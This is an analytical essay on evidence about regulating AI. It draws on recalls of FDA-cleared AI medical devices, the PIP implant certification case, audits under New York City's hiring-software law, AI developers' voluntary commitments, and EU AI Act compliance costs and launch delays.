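### Recalls of AI medical devices in the United States

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. In the US, a recall can mean a repair or a warning as well as removal from the market.

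The 60 recalled devices accounted for 182 recall events, because some were recalled several times. Of those events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Even so, about 97% of all the devices studied had no recall in their first year after clearance. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the 182 events.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for type of manufacturer, medical specialty and period of clearance. Validation meant a test on past patients' data or a trial with new patients.

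Nearly all the devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one but does not require a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can therefore pass from one device to the next. A new scan reader may be cleared because it resembles an older one, which was itself cleared because it resembled an even older one, without anyone having shown that any of them helps patients. The recalls therefore show how a fairly lenient check performed, and a stricter one might have done better.

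A follow-up study makes the case for stricter checks look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by the end of August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

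If the 218 devices without a study had been recalled at the same rate as those with one, there would have been about 11 fewer recalls, or one fewer for every 19 extra studies. This assumes that the missing studies caused the whole difference. After Ren and colleagues accounted for other features, devices with no information had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study. The plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. The researchers still counted this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability.

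Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of the software-only devices, so some of the recalls may have had little to do with AI.

Neither study can show that a trial would have prevented a particular recall. A company that pays for a trial may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls also depend on whether someone notices the fault. Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early, but more doctors also have a chance to notice a fault in a widely sold device. The study did not count errors that manufacturers corrected in ordinary software updates.

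Even a reported study may not prove much. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study, but details of the study's design were reported for only four of those 13.

The American record moderately supports the AI Act's requirement for evidence about the system itself. Under a test of equivalence, the hiring firm could have defended its first version by pointing to a rival tool that penalised career breaks just as heavily. However, recalls would be a poor way to judge hiring software, because its mistakes are harder to notice than a missed tumour.

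### What the certifier missed in the PIP scandal

More than 400,000 women worldwide received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) that contained industrial-grade silicone, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices* (2019). The gel was prone to leak and cause inflammation. The implants had the CE marking, and a notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved both PIP's quality system and the implant's design.

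A ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), describes the PIP case. TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. The implant's design file named an approved gel made by Nusil, but PIP used a different one from October 2002. The fraud lasted until French health inspectors visited the factory in March 2010.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors looked at PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. In 2004, PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Anyone who compared the gel orders with the production figures could have seen that something was wrong.

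The certifier argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials for many products and might have been using up old stock. It also argued that the reported rupture rate had stayed at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers' rates, and had risen only in late 2009. If so, complaints from patients and surgeons would not have exposed the fraud for years, and a factory inspection had a better chance of catching it.

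TÜV Rheinland said in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP had systematically hidden the evidence. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud.

The civil courts had to decide whether a deceived certifier could also be at fault. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law.

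A French appeal court then found the certifier liable in 2021. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in all (Cour d'appel d’Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents did not show that the women had the certified model.

In May 2023, the Cour de cassation agreed that the gap between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it partly overturned the lower court's ruling for contradicting itself. The lower court had blamed the certifier for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The case went to an appeal court in Lyon. In two further PIP rulings in 2024, the Cour de cassation held that the certifier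 could be liable because inspections it should have made might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

The PIP case is a warning about relying on checks of procedures and documents for AI. An AI provider can replace the model in its product far more easily than PIP replaced its gel, and customers may not see a difference. An auditor could look for a mismatch here too, for instance by comparing the supplier's bills for using the approved model with the number of CVs the tool scored. But PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it doesn't show how often certifiers catch honest mistakes or how many companies behave better because they expect an audit.

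### How the reform of device rules caused delays

Mezher (2017) noted in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's reform of its medical device rules. The resulting Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. It also requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers and stricter vetting of notified bodies. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies, as adopted in 2024, provides for periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones.

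The stricter rules took effect before there were enough assessors, known as notified bodies, to apply them. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023, to prevent shortages, the EU extended the deadlines for devices with older certificates to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

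Patients were therefore worse off in two ways. Some manufacturers had to wait to sell new devices, and many older devices stayed on sale without passing the stricter assessment. The EU has repeated part of this pattern with AI. It adopted duties before the standards were ready, then postponed those duties. Providers of hiring tools probably won't have to queue for certificates because they assess their own tools, but AI in medical devices needs assessment by some of the same notified bodies that were overloaded before.

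### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use hiring software, not to the companies that make it. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor checks it for bias every year and the employer publishes a summary of the audit and gives the required notices.

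The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination under an American rule of thumb. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

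*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, tested what a job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and applicant notices published by 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 reports and 13 notices.

Many employers appear to be breaking the law, but these figures don't prove it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, has decided that its recruiters have the final say, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't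 apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law did keep that employer from using the software there, although nobody knows whether the software was biased.

The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8, and auditors interviewed for related research said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues point out that withholding an audit can be rational, because the fine would be at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad result could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

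In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects half of the white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants of unknown race, and all of them were Black, it would have selected 45 of 150, and the true ratio would be 0.6. When the researchers made that worst-case assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios they could examine might have been below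 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%. Some audits did not use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random number generator.

Merging data from several jobs can hide bias too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 50 men and 25 women for the first, and 25 men and 50 women for the second. In each job, one sex is selected at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. When the data are merged, the tool has selected 75 men and 75 women, so the ratio is 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its example appears to merge data in this way, even across employers.

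In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. It adds that when the auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

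Local Law 144 has made some biased results public, but there is little sign that it has kept biased tools out of use. The law is a weak test of the European approach, because the AI Act puts duties on providers, requires their systems to meet set standards, and makes them document and register any exemption they claim. The comparison of one problem with 17 is more relevant to Europe, because an authority with the right to see a technical file still needs staff who can recognise what is wrong with it.

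### Have AI developers kept their promises?

Voluntary commitments show what companies do when no authority can punish them for doing less. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to publish reports on their significant new models, including their safety evaluations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight such promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights against theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. As with the missing hiring audits, a zero means that a company published no evidence, and it may have had good security that it didn't describe.

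The Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2025 found that, of seven developers, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological attacks. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades deserve some caution, but readers can check whether a company has published a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of independent experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025. These frameworks are plans, so they don't show how a particular model performed.

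Some companies published their test results late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the initial release experimental, and published its model card, the document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a similar document because it did not consider the model a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

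Google and OpenAI each decided for itself what the promise covered, much as employers do under Local Law 144. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories less discretion, because it ties the Model Report to when the model is placed on the market, whatever the company calls the release. That is a good argument for binding definitions and dates. But a report's timing doesn't prove that the model was safe, and these studies don't show that publishing test results has stopped a dangerous release.

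### What the rules cost a provider

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

These figures assume that providers already do much of the work. In the study behind them, consultants estimated that a provider that did none of it would pay about €29,000 per system. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. All of these are forecasts made before the Act took its final form, and nobody can yet compare them with actual costs.

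The gap between the estimates led to a dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned in 2021 that compliance could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, a policy institute that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that this figure applied only to a company that had to build a quality management system from scratch.

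Both sides have a point. For the invented hiring firm, which has a turnover of €4 million, the cost depends on whether it already has a suitable quality system. If it does, the Commission's lower estimates come to between €9,000 and €14,500, or less than 0.4% of turnover. If it has to build one, the first year could cost over €400,000, or about 10% of turnover. That same €400,000 would be about 0.004% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, though a large company would need a more elaborate system.

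The best argument that such rules favour large firms is that a company with more sales can more easily absorb the fixed cost of complying. A small firm may also lack a lawyer who can tell it which duties apply. David Sacks made a related charge of regulatory capture against Dario Amodei's plan for frontier models, but the rules for hiring tools can put small firms at a disadvantage whatever anyone's motives are.

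The legislature addresses this with lighter duties for smaller companies, such as simplified documentation and quality management. These should reduce the fixed cost, though nobody has yet measured by how much. The duties can only be relaxed so far, because a firm with 20 employees can sell a tool that screens as many applicants as a large company's, and the applicants it rejects lose just as much.

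Whether the cost is worth paying depends on what the work prevents. The first version of the firm's tool missed 18% of qualified women, and the second missed 12%. If 100,000 qualified women pass through the tool each year, the second version wrongly excludes 6,000 fewer of them. At the highest cost estimate, about €416,000 in the first year, the firm pays about €70 for each of those women. Crediting the law with the whole improvement overstates its benefit if the firm would have run the tests anyway. If the first version had already been fair, the firm would have paid the same amount without preventing any wrongful exclusions.

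### Do the rules delay useful products?

The evidence on small firms consists mostly of what they say they might do. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by the German initiative appliedAI, 33% expected their systems to count as high-risk, far more than the 5% to 15% of AI applications the Commission had assumed. Half expected the AI Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. They answered before the Act's text was final, and those considering such a step may not take it. Uncertainty about which systems are high-risk is also a burden. When appliedAI later classified 106 business uses of AI, it found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't tell which group the remaining 40% belonged in.

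Delayed launches are easier to document, but laws other than the AI Act caused the best-known ones. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after it opened in the US and Britain, because Ireland's privacy regulator had questions. Meta held back its AI assistant in June 2024 after the same regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' posts, and launched it in March 2025. Apple cited competition rules when it postponed its AI features. The AI Act's high-risk duties can't have caused any of these delays.

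Europeans got some extra protection from the delay to Bard, because Google increased transparency and changed users' controls before launching it in the EU. But when a device is delayed only by a notified body's backlog, patients gain nothing from the wait. More assessors and earlier standards would reduce that kind of delay without weakening the requirements.

Regulation can also prevent products from being released. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. The effect on AI should be smaller, because that law applied to almost any app that handled personal data, while the AI Act's heavier duties cover a limited list of uses. Still,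 the study suggests that counting postponed launches can miss much of the cost. Some of the lost apps were probably useless or intrusive, but others might have become popular.

Supporters reply that checks create trust, which helps companies sell. An employer that can't test a hiring tool itself may be more willing to buy one that has passed an assessment. This argument holds only if the check separates good products from bad ones, because otherwise passing it helps sell both. PIP's implants carried the CE marking throughout the fraud, which gave surgeons and patients reason to trust them.
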